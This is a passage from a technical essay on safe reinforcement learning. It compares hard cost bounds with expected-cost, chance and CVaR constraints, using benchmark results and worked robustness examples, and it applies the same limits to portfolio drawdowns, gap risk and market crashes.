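In practice, the required penalty can be enormous, because it grows as breaches become rarer. If risking a breach earns 6 more and a breach requires ten independent failures, each with probability 1%, the breach probability p is 10⁻²⁰ and the penalty n must exceed 6 × 10²⁰. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so an ordinary reward added to such a penalty would be rounded away. Sootla and colleagues had numerical trouble with a penalty of only 10,000.

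A hard bound also requires the designer to know less. The designer has to know only which outcomes are possible, whereas setting n requires knowing how small the probability of a breach can be and how much an agent could gain by risking one. The penalty has an advantage when no safe policy exists, because a large n then leads the agent to make a breach as unlikely as it can.

### Harm below the bound

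A hard bound also doesn't penalize harm within the budget. Of the five options in the first section, the agent chooses option B, which always causes 20 units of harm, over option A, which causes none, because B's reward is 3 higher. An overseer might well think that gain too small to justify the harm.

Adding an expected-cost penalty fixes this. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, option B scores 4 − 20λ and option A scores 1, so the agent switches to option A once λ exceeds 0.15. The bound still rules out options C, D and E, whatever the value of λ. Combining the two adds little difficulty when the designer can identify the unsafe actions, because removing them leaves an ordinary problem to which the designer can add either a penalty or a limit on mean cost. A limit on mean cost may require the agent to randomize, but only among safe actions.

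### Tail costs on navigation tasks

Experiments can test whether trained agents control large costs. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its ten highest-cost test episodes, out of 100, is within the budget of 25. A policy that fails this test must also have broken a hard bound of 25 in at least one episode.

The table gives their full results for the five standard algorithms from the first section, all of which limit the mean. In PointGoal1, a simulated robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. PointGoal2 is a harder version, and in PointButton1 the robot has to press the right button.

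| Task | Algorithm | Seeds | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of worst tenth | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Lagrangian SAC | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| | Lagrangian TRPO | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| | Lagrangian PPO | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | Lagrangian TRPO | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
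| | Lagrangian SAC | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| | Lagrangian TRPO | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

In every row, the worst tenth of episodes had a cost at least four times the budget. Training kept the mean cost within the budget in only one of the nine rows, CPO on PointGoal1, so that is the only case here of a constraint that held on average but failed in the tail.

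A second set of tests includes a clearer case. On PointPush1, where the robot has to push an object, one method had a mean cost of 20 but averaged 204 over the worst tenth of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the ratio as 10.2, but when costs are never negative, the worst tenth cannot average more than ten times the mean. The excess must come from rounding, so the true ratio is close to ten, which means that at least 99% of the total cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes.

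### Four stricter kinds of constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of constraint meant to control more than the mean.

- Feasibility gating trains a critic to predict whether a violation lies ahead. In one version, the agent pursues reward where the critic predicts safety and tries only to avoid violations elsewhere.
- Budget as state follows Sauté RL.
- A tail-driven Lagrangian raises λ when the CVaR of the ten most recent episodes is too high, or when their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation is.
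- A quantile critic, of the kind described earlier, penalizes actions with a high predicted tail cost.

The 38 training attempts, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1, all used a single seed. On PointGoal1, return fell towards zero as the constraints became stricter, while the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. For methods with a multiplier λ, return stayed high only when λ was close to zero, and then even the mean cost was far over budget. Only the tail-driven Lagrangian and the quantile critic were tried on PointButton1, where return was near zero and the average cost of the worst tenth was 200 to 420.

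Some of these methods had little information. The CVaR version of the tail-driven Lagrangian adjusted λ using the worst tenth of a ten-episode window, which is just the episode with the highest cost. The budget-as-state method, which comes closest to a hard bound, had only four settings. These results are therefore weak evidence about what well-tuned versions could do.

### Success on locomotion tasks

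The results were much better on four locomotion tasks with a speed limit. On these tasks, Tetteh and Fleming also tested OQ-SAC, their adaptation of ORAC, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the predicted tail cost from the predicted reward. Each cell below gives the return, then the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
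| OQ-SAC | 2,868; 0 | 877; 1.0 | 2,656; 0.9 | 1,617; 10.7 |
| Lagrangian SAC | 3,255; 597 | 1,164; 97 | 2,909; 6.1 | 1,273; 6.8 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 3,146; 581 | 517; 18 | 171; 15 | 551; 54 |
| WCSAC | 2,756; 0 | 1,016; 180 | −683; 4.5 | 481; 34 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe for every seed on three tasks and for four of the five seeds on Walker2d, where the fifth averaged 28.3. Lagrangian SAC, which limits only the mean cost, was tail-safe for every seed on Ant and Walker2d. WCSAC was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant, but it learned nothing useful on Ant.

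Lowering the limit on the mean also helped. Lagrangian SAC became tail-safe on HalfCheetah when trained with a limit of 10 and on Hopper with a limit of 5. Lagrangian PPO became tail-safe on Hopper with a limit of 5, but none of the limits tried made it tail-safe on HalfCheetah. Each attempt used one seed.

One variant of OQ-SAC replaces the predicted tail cost with the predicted mean. Because λ is fixed, this variant is an expected-cost penalty with optimistic exploration, so its results are the most relevant to choosing between a bound and a penalty. It was tail-safe for all three seeds on both HalfCheetah and Hopper, and on Hopper its return was higher than the full method's (1,246 compared with 877).

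On HalfCheetah, λ was 25 and the robot earned a reward of only about 3 per step, so the penalty for a step of speeding was about eight times the reward for a step. A robot can avoid that penalty by running slightly slower. When the safest behaviour also earns nearly the highest reward, a penalty and a hard bound lead to the same policy.

### Why the tasks may differ

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control the tail when it reliably produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In 200 further tests of one OQ-SAC policy per task, all episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d were within budget, and the median returns of these safe episodes were above 2,900. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some episodes were both safe and rewarding, but only 7% of all episodes were safe. One possible reason is that hazards lie where the robot has to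 cross, so a penalty on cost also discourages progress.

They tested this idea by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one seed for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

The tail grew steadily worse as hazards were packed more densely, except in the case with two hazards. That case shows why the share of safe episodes is not enough. Of its 100 episodes, 94 were within budget, but the worst tenth had an average cost of 116, so the six over budget must have averaged at least 177.

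The explanation remains tentative. At least one method succeeded on every locomotion task and none succeeded on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible. Most results come from three seeds, and each tail estimate is based on ten episodes. OQ-SAC also used a λ chosen for each task.

### Other benchmark results

Other experiments have controlled the cost of the worst episodes on navigation tasks. McCarthy and colleagues trained agents on a modified PointGoal1 with 400 steps per episode and a cost budget of 10. Lagrangian SAC had a return of 35.1 and a mean cost of 15.5. ORAC, trained to limit the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes, reduced that average to 10.0 with a return of 32.8. On PointButton1, its average for the worst quarter was 12.7, slightly over budget. These agents trained for five million steps, compared with one million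 for nearly all of Tetteh and Fleming's. Averaging the worst quarter is also a milder test than averaging the worst tenth.

Training time may matter a great deal. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that neither of its two methods was within budget on PointGoal after one million steps.

In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents for ten million steps with six seeds and a cost budget of 25. Their algorithm compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution of acceptable costs. If the two are close enough, the next update optimizes reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost. They compared it with CPO, Sauté RL, Simmer and EVO, which fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the highest costs. In the Circle tasks, the robot must drive in a circle without leaving a safe zone. Each cell gives the share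 of episodes within budget during the last fifth of training, then the average return of those episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointCircle1 | CarCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8%; 19.2 | 25.7%; 22.9 | 77.5%; 47.2 | 57.8%; 18.2 |
| Sauté RL | 56.3%; 14.3 | 57.5%; 17.5 | 99.2%; 41.3 | 99.8%; 14.3 |
| Simmer | 85.8%; 12.3 | 69.8%; 15.6 | 91.5%; 40.8 | 97.7%; 14.5 |
| EVO | 98.8%; 3.7 | 99.7%; 3.2 | 99.0%; 44.3 | 99.5%; 15.6 |
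| SteinGate | 98.7%; 9.8 | 99.8%; 12.7 | 99.2%; 46.2 | 99.7%; 16.8 |

Sauté RL kept many more episodes within budget than CPO on every task, so aiming for a hard bound made a difference. SteinGate almost always stayed within budget and still earned some reward on PointGoal1, where Tetteh and Fleming's stricter constraints had failed. But these figures show how often episodes went over budget, not by how much, and SteinGate treats all costs above the budget as equal. On PointGoal1, 1.3% of its episodes went over. If their average cost was more than about 192, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes would exceed the budget even if every other episode had zero cost.

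Claims of perfect safety need the same care. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduced EVO, reports zero constraint violations during training, but its learning curves show average costs and its main theorem bounds the expected cost. When Chemingui and colleagues counted individual episodes, 1.2% of EVO's episodes on PointGoal1 were over budget.

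A policy's average cost and its tail cost often fall on the same side of the limit. *BCPPO* compares seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each, using a specially designed cost. Of the 175 trained policies, 18 met the limit on average but exceeded it in their worst 5% of episodes, and most combinations of method and task had no such case. Each policy had only 20 test episodes, so the "worst 5%" was the single highest-cost episode. A policy with a 1% chance of disaster in any given episode would complete all 20 without one about 82% of the time.

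Results for the same algorithm also vary between papers. On PointGoal1, Keswani and colleagues report a mean cost of 20 and a return of 15 for Lagrangian SAC, while Tetteh and Fleming report 48 and 25.4. When two versions of one method differ this much, it is hard to attribute small differences between methods to their constraints.

### What the theorem promises and what training delivers

In the SteinGate comparison, Sauté RL exceeded the budget in about 44% of its episodes on PointGoal1. This does not contradict Sauté RL's theorem, which applies to the exact solution under an infinite penalty. Training uses a finite penalty and a neural network to search for an approximate solution.

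The hazards in PointGoal1 do not move, so a robot that starts outside them and stays still satisfies the hard bound at no cost, though this policy is useless. Tetteh and Fleming's strictest agents earned almost no reward and still had worst-tenth average costs above 130, so they had not even learned to avoid the hazards. Their failure is better evidence of a problem with the training than of an unachievable bound.

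Expected-cost constraints have the same gap between theory and training, as the eight rows with mean costs above the limit show. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that experiments can only estimate an expected cost, because it is an average over infinitely many runs. Its own tests average costs over a finite number of separate evaluation runs.

The four premises therefore support a hard bound only if something enforces it. McMahan and Zhu guarantee that the agent stays within budget by removing the actions that could break it, so a policy cannot choose them however much reward they offer. If training alone has to keep the agent within the bound, the evidence comes from testing, and the tests can include too few episodes to reveal rare breaches. OQ-SAC incurred no cost in any test episode on HalfCheetah, but 100 episodes without a breach rule out only breach probabilities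 above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

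## When the probabilities are wrong

Designers often know what can go wrong without knowing how likely it is. Suppose option C's cost of 1,000 has a probability of 0.01, not the assumed 0.001. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 100 instead of 10, four times the limit of 25. Option B still costs 20 on every run, so an agent that chose it under the hard bound stays within budget.

Much smaller errors can break the other limits. The table shows which option the agent takes under each limit, and how likely that option's bad outcome can be before the option breaks the limit.

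| Limit | Option taken | Assumed probability of bad outcome | Highest probability within the limit | Tolerated factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | E | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 5% chance constraint | D | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | C | 0.1% | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| Hard bound | B | no bad outcome | – | any |

Options E and C tolerate the same factor of error in the probability of their bad outcomes, but an error of that size is much easier to make for option C, because its bad outcome occurs about once in 1,000 test runs, compared with about 100 times for option E.

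### Why a hard bound does not depend on probabilities

The recursion for minimal budgets doesn't use probabilities, so it can work with a model whose probabilities are wrong. Castellano and colleagues call an estimated model consistent if it gives a positive probability to exactly the same transitions as the true model, with and without damage. They prove in one line that any consistent model leads to the correct minimal budgets, because the recursion takes a maximum over the possible next states, which are the same in both models.

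For the delivery robot, the shortcut therefore needs a budget of 2 whether it leads to the ice half the time or once in a thousand trips. If the model includes transitions that can't happen, the maximum covers more cases, so the budgets may be larger than necessary but never too small. A missing transition is more serious because it can make the budgets too small.

Wrong probabilities can still reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the robot has a damage budget of 2. It earns 8 on the gravel road, and on the shortcut it earns 10 if it avoids the ice and 4 if it doesn't. A designer who thinks the probability of hitting the ice is 0.1 expects 9.4 from the shortcut and sends the robot that way. If the true probability is 0.5, the shortcut earns only 7 on average, which is 1 less per trip than the gravel road, but the robot still never causes more than 2 units of damage.

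The same is true of drawdown limits. In the earlier two-period example, an asset had a 0.6 probability of gaining 10% and otherwise lost 10%, and the best policy under Hsieh's rule had an expected final wealth of 106.88. If the probability of a gain is really 0.4, that policy still keeps every path within the 20% limit, but its expected final wealth is only 94.08, and the investor would have done better on average to hold cash.

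### How far each guarantee can move

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose this distance is at most ε for the assumed and true distributions of C, and C is always between 0 and M.

The probability of exceeding the budget can differ by at most ε, since exceeding the budget is an event.

The mean of C is the area under the graph of the probability that C > t, from t = 0 to t = M. Its height differs by at most ε at each t, so the mean differs by at most εM.

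CVaR is the minimum over w of w + (1/α) × the mean of max(C − w, 0). For any w from 0 to M, max(C − w, 0) lies between 0 and M, so its mean differs by at most εM between the two distributions, and the whole expression differs by at most εM/α. Two functions that are never more than εM/α apart have minimums at most εM/α apart, so CVaR also differs by at most εM/α.

A hard bound can fail at any ε above zero, because the true distribution can then include an outcome that the assumed one lacks, with a loss of M. If the true distribution adds no outcomes to the assumed one, the bound holds however large ε is.

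When the probability of option C's bad outcome rises from 0.001 to 0.01, ε is 0.009, and all three differences are as large as these formulas allow.

| Quantity | Largest possible change | Change for M = 1,000, α = 0.1, ε = 0.009 | Option C before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | εM | 9 | 1, then 10 |
| Probability of exceeding the budget | ε | 0.9 percentage points | 0.1%, then 1% |
| CVaR | εM/α | 90 | 10, then 100 |
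| Largest possible cost | none without new outcomes | 0 | 1,000, then 1,000 |

A designer who can bound ε can allow for the error in advance. If ε is at most 0.009, an assumed mean of at most 16 guarantees a true mean of at most 25, and an assumed violation probability of at most 4.1% guarantees a true one of at most 5%. For CVaR, the allowance would be 90, which is more than the whole budget. It is smaller than the budget only if ε is below αd/M, which is 0.0025 here.

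Small errors at each step can add up to a large ε over a run. If the transition probabilities at every step are within η of the true ones in total variation, the distributions over H-step runs can differ by up to 1 − (1 − η)^H. With η = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 9.5%.

### How CVaR protects the mean

CVaR is more useful against wrong probabilities than the table suggests, because a CVaR limit also protects the mean. Chow and colleagues use a second formula for CVaR, its dual form:

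CVaR = maximum over ξ of the mean of ξ × C,

where ξ gives each outcome a weight between 0 and 1/α, and the weights average 1 under the assumed distribution. Each weight multiplies the probability of its outcome. To raise the mean as far as possible, one multiplies the probabilities of the costliest outcomes by 1/α until the new probabilities add up to 1. This uses up exactly the worst fraction α of the distribution, so the new mean is the CVaR.

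CVaR is therefore the highest mean cost under any distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as assumed. At α = 0.1, an agent that meets a CVaR limit of 25 has a true mean cost of at most 25, even if the designer underestimated the probability of every disaster tenfold. If option C's bad outcome is ten times as likely as assumed, C's mean cost rises to 10, the same as its CVaR under the assumed distribution. An agent that took option E under the mean limit has no such protection, because E's bad outcome would be certain if it were ten times as likely, and the mean cost would be 100.

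This guarantee doesn't depend on M, so it also covers very large losses. An option with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 has a CVaR of 10 at α = 0.1. If the loss is really ten times as likely, the mean loss is still only 10.

A designer may also want the CVaR itself to stay within the limit. If no outcome is more than K times as likely as assumed, the highest possible CVaR at level α equals the assumed CVaR at level α/K, because the factors K and 1/α multiply. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) uses this result to turn a worst-case problem into an ordinary CVaR problem. With α = 0.1 and K = 10, the designer calculates CVaR at 0.01. Option C's CVaR is then 100, so the agent rejects option C and takes option B.

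### Errors at every step

Chow and colleagues extend the dual form to runs with many steps. In their version, an adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors whose product along any run is at most 1/α. The highest mean cost the adversary can cause is the CVaR of the whole run's cost. In general, the adversary's changes must depend on what has happened so far, as they do in the version in Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

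The limit on the product matters when the same error recurs. Suppose a designer thinks a robot slips on 1% of steps, but the true figure is 2%. Over ten steps, a run with three slips is about 7.5 times as likely as assumed, and a run with four is about 15 times as likely. At α = 0.1, the guarantee allows a factor of at most 10, so the theorem does not apply. The mean cost may still be within budget because four slips in ten steps are rare, but it would exceed the budget if the cost of those runs were large enough.

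Robust Markov decision processes account for errors in the transition probabilities at every step. The designer specifies a set of possible probabilities, usually all those close to an estimate, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case mean return over this set. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agent can learn such a policy from the same samples as an ordinary one.

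Most of this research assumes that the set is rectangular, meaning the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for each state, or each state and action, independently of the others. This assumption keeps the problem tractable. Ni and Lai note that without it, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general. Chow and colleagues cite one exception, in which the adversary can change the probabilities only a limited number of times during a run, and Grand-Clément covers a set of this kind under the name "lightning does not strike twice".

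Chow and colleagues consider rectangular sets very conservative, because these sets allow the worst-case probabilities at every step. If a disaster requires ten failures in a row, and each can be twice as likely as estimated, a rectangular set allows the disaster to be 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely as estimated. CVaR at α = 0.5 would allow only a factor of 2 for the whole run. Which is more realistic depends on where the error comes from. If a faulty sensor missed half of all failures while the designer was collecting data, every estimated failure probability is half the true value, and 1,024 is the right factor. If only one of the ten estimates is off by that much, the right factor is 2.

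This also limits when Ni and Lai's rule of replacing α with α/K is valid. The rule is correct if K bounds the error in the probability of a complete run, but Ni and Lai apply it when K bounds the error in each transition. Those errors multiply over a run, so the true worst case can be far higher than the CVaR at α/K.

Their paper also lets K vary with the state and action, so a designer could allow a factor of 1.1 on roads where the robot has driven thousands of times and a factor of 5 on ice. The algorithm for this version extends Chow and colleagues' method and is identical to it when every factor is 1. It therefore may not find the best policy, a flaw that Hau and colleagues found in the original method.

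### Other ways to describe the uncertainty

The results also depend on how the designer measures the distance between distributions. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropic value at risk (EVaR) is the highest mean cost over all distributions within a divergence of −ln α. For option C at α = 0.1, the EVaR is about 432, while the CVaR is 10. Because this divergence is an average of logarithms, a limit on it lets a rare outcome become hundreds of times more likely, as long as the probabilities of common outcomes don't change too much.

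A designer who worries about large errors in very small probabilities may want that caution, but EVaR is harder to optimize. Hau and colleagues show that Ni and Lai's 2022 dynamic program for EVaR gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. They derive a correct version for evaluating policies, but it can't reliably find the best policy.

Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for both how much probability moves and how far. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) notes that there is usually no formula for the worst-case transition probabilities in either Wasserstein or Kullback–Leibler sets. An algorithm then has to approximate them.

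A designer with several candidate models can instead give each a probability and calculate CVaR over all of them together. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) proves that this CVaR is the worst mean an adversary can cause by changing both the probabilities of the models and the transition probabilities within them, again by a total factor of at most 1/α. But an option can meet a limit on the combined CVaR and still exceed that limit under one of the models. Suppose option C's bad outcome has a probability of 0.001 under a model that the designer considers 90% likely, and 0.01 under another that is 10% likely. The overall probability is 0.0019 and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 19, which is within the limit of 25, but if the less likely model is correct, the CVaR is 100.

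### Assuming the wrong shape

A designer can know the exact mean and standard deviation of the cost and still get the tail wrong. The table compares the true CVaR of three options at α = 0.1 with the CVaR of a Gaussian that has the same mean and standard deviation. The last column gives the highest CVaR possible for that mean and standard deviation, which is the left side of the Cantelli condition and equals μ + 3σ at this α.

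| Option | Mean | Standard deviation | True CVaR | Gaussian CVaR | Highest possible CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 31.6 | 10 | 56 | 96 |
| D | 10 | 99.5 | 100 | 185 | 308 |
| E | 10 | 30 | 100 | 63 | 100 |

Options C and E look almost equally risky under the Gaussian, although E's true CVaR is ten times C's. All three Gaussian values are above 25, so the agent would take option B and wrongly reject option C, whose true CVaR is within the limit.

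The Gaussian formula can also make an unacceptable option appear acceptable. A cost of 39 with probability 0.1 has a Gaussian CVaR of 24.4, which is within the limit, but its true CVaR is 39. At α = 0.1, for options with a single bad outcome and no other cost, the formula overestimates CVaR when the bad outcome has a probability below about 3.7% and underestimates it between 3.7% and 10%. An engineer therefore can't correct for the wrong distribution shape by always adding or always subtracting a margin.

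Gaussian estimates of the violation probability can be much further off, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* showed with its battery task. On the paper's navigation task, a Gaussian estimate would be about 30,000 times too low.

### Heavy tails

Some losses have no known maximum, and very large ones are much more common than under a Gaussian distribution. Suppose the probability of a loss greater than t is (10/t)^a for every t above 10. A smaller exponent a gives a heavier tail.

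| Exponent a | Mean | Probability of more than 100 | Probability of more than 1,000 | CVaR at α = 0.1 | CVaR at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1% | 0.01% | 63 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 139 | 646 |

If the designer assumes an exponent of 2 and the true one is 1.5, the mean rises by half and the CVaR at α = 0.01 more than triples. If the true exponent is 1 or less, both are infinite.

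The total variation bounds on the mean and CVaR don't help here, because they are infinite when there is no maximum cost M. The dual form doesn't apply either, because for any α, a high enough cost is more than 1/α times as likely as assumed. The chance constraint still has a useful guarantee. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.105, so the probability of exceeding any budget differs by at most 10.5 percentage points. A hard bound rules out any action with an uncapped cost, under either exponent.

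The designer may not be able to tell from the data which exponent is right. For a true exponent a and n observed costs, the standard error of the usual estimate is about a/√n. With 20 costs and a true exponent of 2, the standard error is about 0.45, too large to reliably distinguish 2 from 1.5.

### Too few samples

A small sample can leave the probability of the worst loss uncertain by a large factor, even when the size of that loss is known. Suppose a designer knows that option C's loss is either 0 or 1,000, and sees the loss of 1,000 once in 1,000 test runs. The estimated probability is 0.001 and the estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10. But at 95% confidence the true probability could be as high as 0.0047, which would make the CVaR 47. Even with no losses in 1,000 runs, the CVaR could be as high as 30. The designer would need about 1,200 runs without a loss to be 95% confident that the CVaR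 is at most 25.

Training several critics and checking where they disagree can help identify unreliable estimates. *BCPPO* trains five critics, each skipping a random fifth of the samples in every update, and penalizes actions for which their cost predictions differ. According to the paper, agreement does not prove the predictions correct. If the training data contain no disasters, all five critics may agree on a low cost. The penalty also has no effect when the multiplier on mean cost is zero, which can happen when the average cost is well within its limit.

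### Drawdown control when the average return is unknown

Investors face this problem with an asset's drift, its average rate of return. If volatility is 20% a year, a drift estimate from 25 years of data has a standard error of 20%/√25, or 4 percentage points. An asset that seems to beat cash by 8% a year may really beat it by 2%.

Suppose an investor relies on the 8% estimate and makes the Kelly bet, which is twice wealth. If the true figure is 2%, the long-run growth rate is 2 × 0.02 − 2² × 0.2²/2 = −0.04, so wealth shrinks by about 4% a year and eventually approaches zero. An investor with a 20% drawdown limit would instead bet twice the cushion. The cushion would shrink in the same way, but wealth would never fall more than 20% below its peak, provided prices didn't jump and the investor traded continuously.

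De Franco, Nicolle and Pham (2020), in *Discrete-time portfolio optimization under maximum drawdown constraint with partial information*, study an investor who trades at intervals and starts with only a rough idea of the drift. They assume that returns have a Gaussian component, so in any period a price could fall almost to zero or rise without limit. Whatever the drift, the investor therefore can't sell short and can hold at most the cushion in risky assets. With a 30% drawdown limit, the cushion is 30% of wealth when wealth is at its peak.

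De Franco and colleagues simulated two strategies with three risky assets, trading every two weeks for a year. One updated its estimate of each asset's drift after every return, while the other treated its initial estimates as certain. The table gives the results over 1,000 simulated years with a 30% drawdown limit.

| | Learns the drift | Keeps its initial estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 9.34% | 6.40% |
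| Standard deviation of final wealth | 11.88% | 16.67% |
| Average maximum drawdown | 1.53% | 6.54% |
| Worst maximum drawdown | 11.74% | 27.18% |

The strategy that kept its initial estimates always put as much as it could into the asset with the highest estimated drift. This lowered its return by about 3 percentage points, but even its worst drawdown was within the limit. The learning strategy held almost nothing at first, then split its holding between two assets, and moved to a single asset only after about half a year.

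The exact figures may be unreliable. With at most 30% of wealth in an asset whose stated volatility is 22% and drift uncertainty is 10%, the standard deviation of final wealth should be about 9%, not the reported 16.67%. The simulated drifts probably varied more than the paper's listed inputs suggest. The neural networks that chose the holdings also learned the limit through a finite penalty, so the proof covers only the set of allowed positions, not the trained policy.

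Hsieh's investor may hold up to ten times the cushion in an asset assumed to lose at most 10%. This investor is also safe under any drift, but only if the asset never loses more than 10%.

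## When losses occur that the model ruled out

A hard bound still holds if the model's probabilities are wrong, but it can fail if the model omits a possible outcome. Suppose option B, which the designer thought would always cost 20, costs 400 in one run out of 1,000. Its mean cost is 0.999 × 20 + 0.001 × 400 = 20.4, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is (0.001 × 400 + 0.099 × 20) / 0.1 = 23.8. Option B therefore still satisfies the expected-cost, chance and CVaR constraints but violates the hard bound, the constraint it was chosen to satisfy.

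### What remains of the guarantee

If the true distribution of C is within ε of the assumed one in total variation, the hard bound C ≤ d fails with probability at most ε. This guarantee is only a chance constraint, which doesn't limit how far C exceeds d. With ε = 0.001, the overlooked outcome could have C = 26, 400 or 10 million. If C had a known maximum M, its mean would be at most d + ε(M − d), but a designer who overlooked an outcome with C = 400 has little reason to trust an estimate of M.

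The risk also adds up over time, as it does under a chance constraint. If Hsieh's investor faces a one in 10,000 chance each day of a return outside the support, the probability of at least one such return is at most about 2.5% over a year of 252 trading days and 25% over ten years.

Suppose the delivery robot's model omits the possibility that the shortcut leads to the ice. The shortcut's minimal budget then drops from 2 to 0, so even a robot that must not cause any damage is allowed to take it. If that robot reaches the ice and slides off, it causes 2 units of damage.

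### Gap risk

The earlier investor has a 20% drawdown limit and, when wealth is at its peak of 100, holds 200 of an asset that supposedly never loses more than 10% in a day. If the asset falls by 25% in a day, the investor loses 50, which leaves wealth at 50% of its peak, below the floor of 80%. A fall of more than 50% would leave the investor in debt.

Fund managers call this gap risk. If the investor holds m times the cushion in the asset and the asset falls by a fraction x before the next trade, the new cushion is the old one times (1 − m × x). It becomes negative when x exceeds 1/m. The table shows three multiples, each starting from a peak of 100.

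| Multiple of the cushion | Holding | Largest fall that respects the floor | Wealth after a 10% fall | Wealth after a 20% fall | Wealth after a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50 | 40% | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| 5 | 100 | 20% | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| 10 | 200 | 10% | 80 | 60 | 40 |

Cont and Tankov (2007), in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, point out a paradox in models without jumps. Continuous trading keeps wealth above the floor in these models, so an investor could raise the expected return indefinitely by choosing larger multiples, apparently without risking the floor. Jumps remove the paradox because, with a larger multiple, a smaller jump can take wealth below the floor.

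In *Effectiveness of CPPI Strategies under Discrete–Time Trading*, Balder, Brandl and Mahayni (2005) attribute such losses to both price jumps and limited liquidity, and they model both causes by restricting when the investor can trade. If the investor can't sell on the way down, a gradual fall of 25% does the same damage as a jump of 25%.

Cont and Tankov fitted a model with jumps to ten years of daily returns on Microsoft and General Motors shares. With their estimates for Microsoft, the probability of breaking the floor within five years rises from about 0.2% at a multiple of 4 to about 3% at 5, 13% at 6 and 92% at 10. These figures depend on the fitted frequency of large jumps, which is hard to estimate from ten years of data.

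The two shares had similar breach probabilities, but the expected loss after a breach was much larger for Microsoft. That loss almost equalled the initial investment when the multiple was 5 and the horizon was three years. Microsoft had risen faster, so the investor typically held more of it when the jump came.

### Evidence from market breaks

On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 index of US shares fell by about 20% and its futures contract fell by 29% (Carlson, 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*). The futures price mattered more to many portfolio insurers because they traded futures, which were cheaper to trade than shares. A 29% fall breaks the floor at any multiple above about 3.4.

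The insurers also couldn't trade continuously. They ran their models periodically and sold in batches, and they began that Monday with sales left over from the previous week, when the index had fallen by more than 9%. At 10:00, half an hour after the market opened, shares that made up 30% of the index's value had not started trading.

Their own selling may have made the fall worse. Carlson reports that the ten largest sellers accounted for half of the futures volume, excluding market makers, and that many of them provided portfolio insurance. In its *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988), the US futures regulator, the CFTC, instead attributed the fall to an unprecedented change in investors' perceptions and denied that trading strategies had started it. Both accounts can be right, since selling can deepen a fall it didn't start. If it does, the worst possible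 return depends partly on how many other investors follow the same rule, and that effect can't be estimated from returns recorded before the rule became popular.

A more recent case is silver, whose price doubled in 2025, rose by more than 50% in January 2026, and then fell by about 30% in a single day, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Boom and bust of the recent silver and gold rush* (2026). A fund that aims for twice silver's daily return lost roughly 60% that day, as sumit (2026) reports in *How a Leveraged ETF Amplified Silver's Historic Selloff*. The last row of the table shows the same loss for an investor who holds twice her wealth in the asset.

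BIS attributes part of the fall to forced selling, both by investors who had to put up more collateral and by leveraged funds that rebalance every day. If a fund has 100 in assets and an exposure of 200, a 10% fall reduces its assets to 80 and its exposure to 180, so it must sell 20 to return to twice its assets. An investor who holds 100, five times a cushion of 20, would have to sell 40 after the same fall. Widespread use of cushion rules could therefore cause more forced selling.

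### How many samples reveal every possible transition

A designer can try to learn the support from data. Castellano and colleagues calculate how many samples this takes, assuming that every transition has a probability of either zero or at least μ. The designer must also be able to sample from any state and action, as in a simulator.

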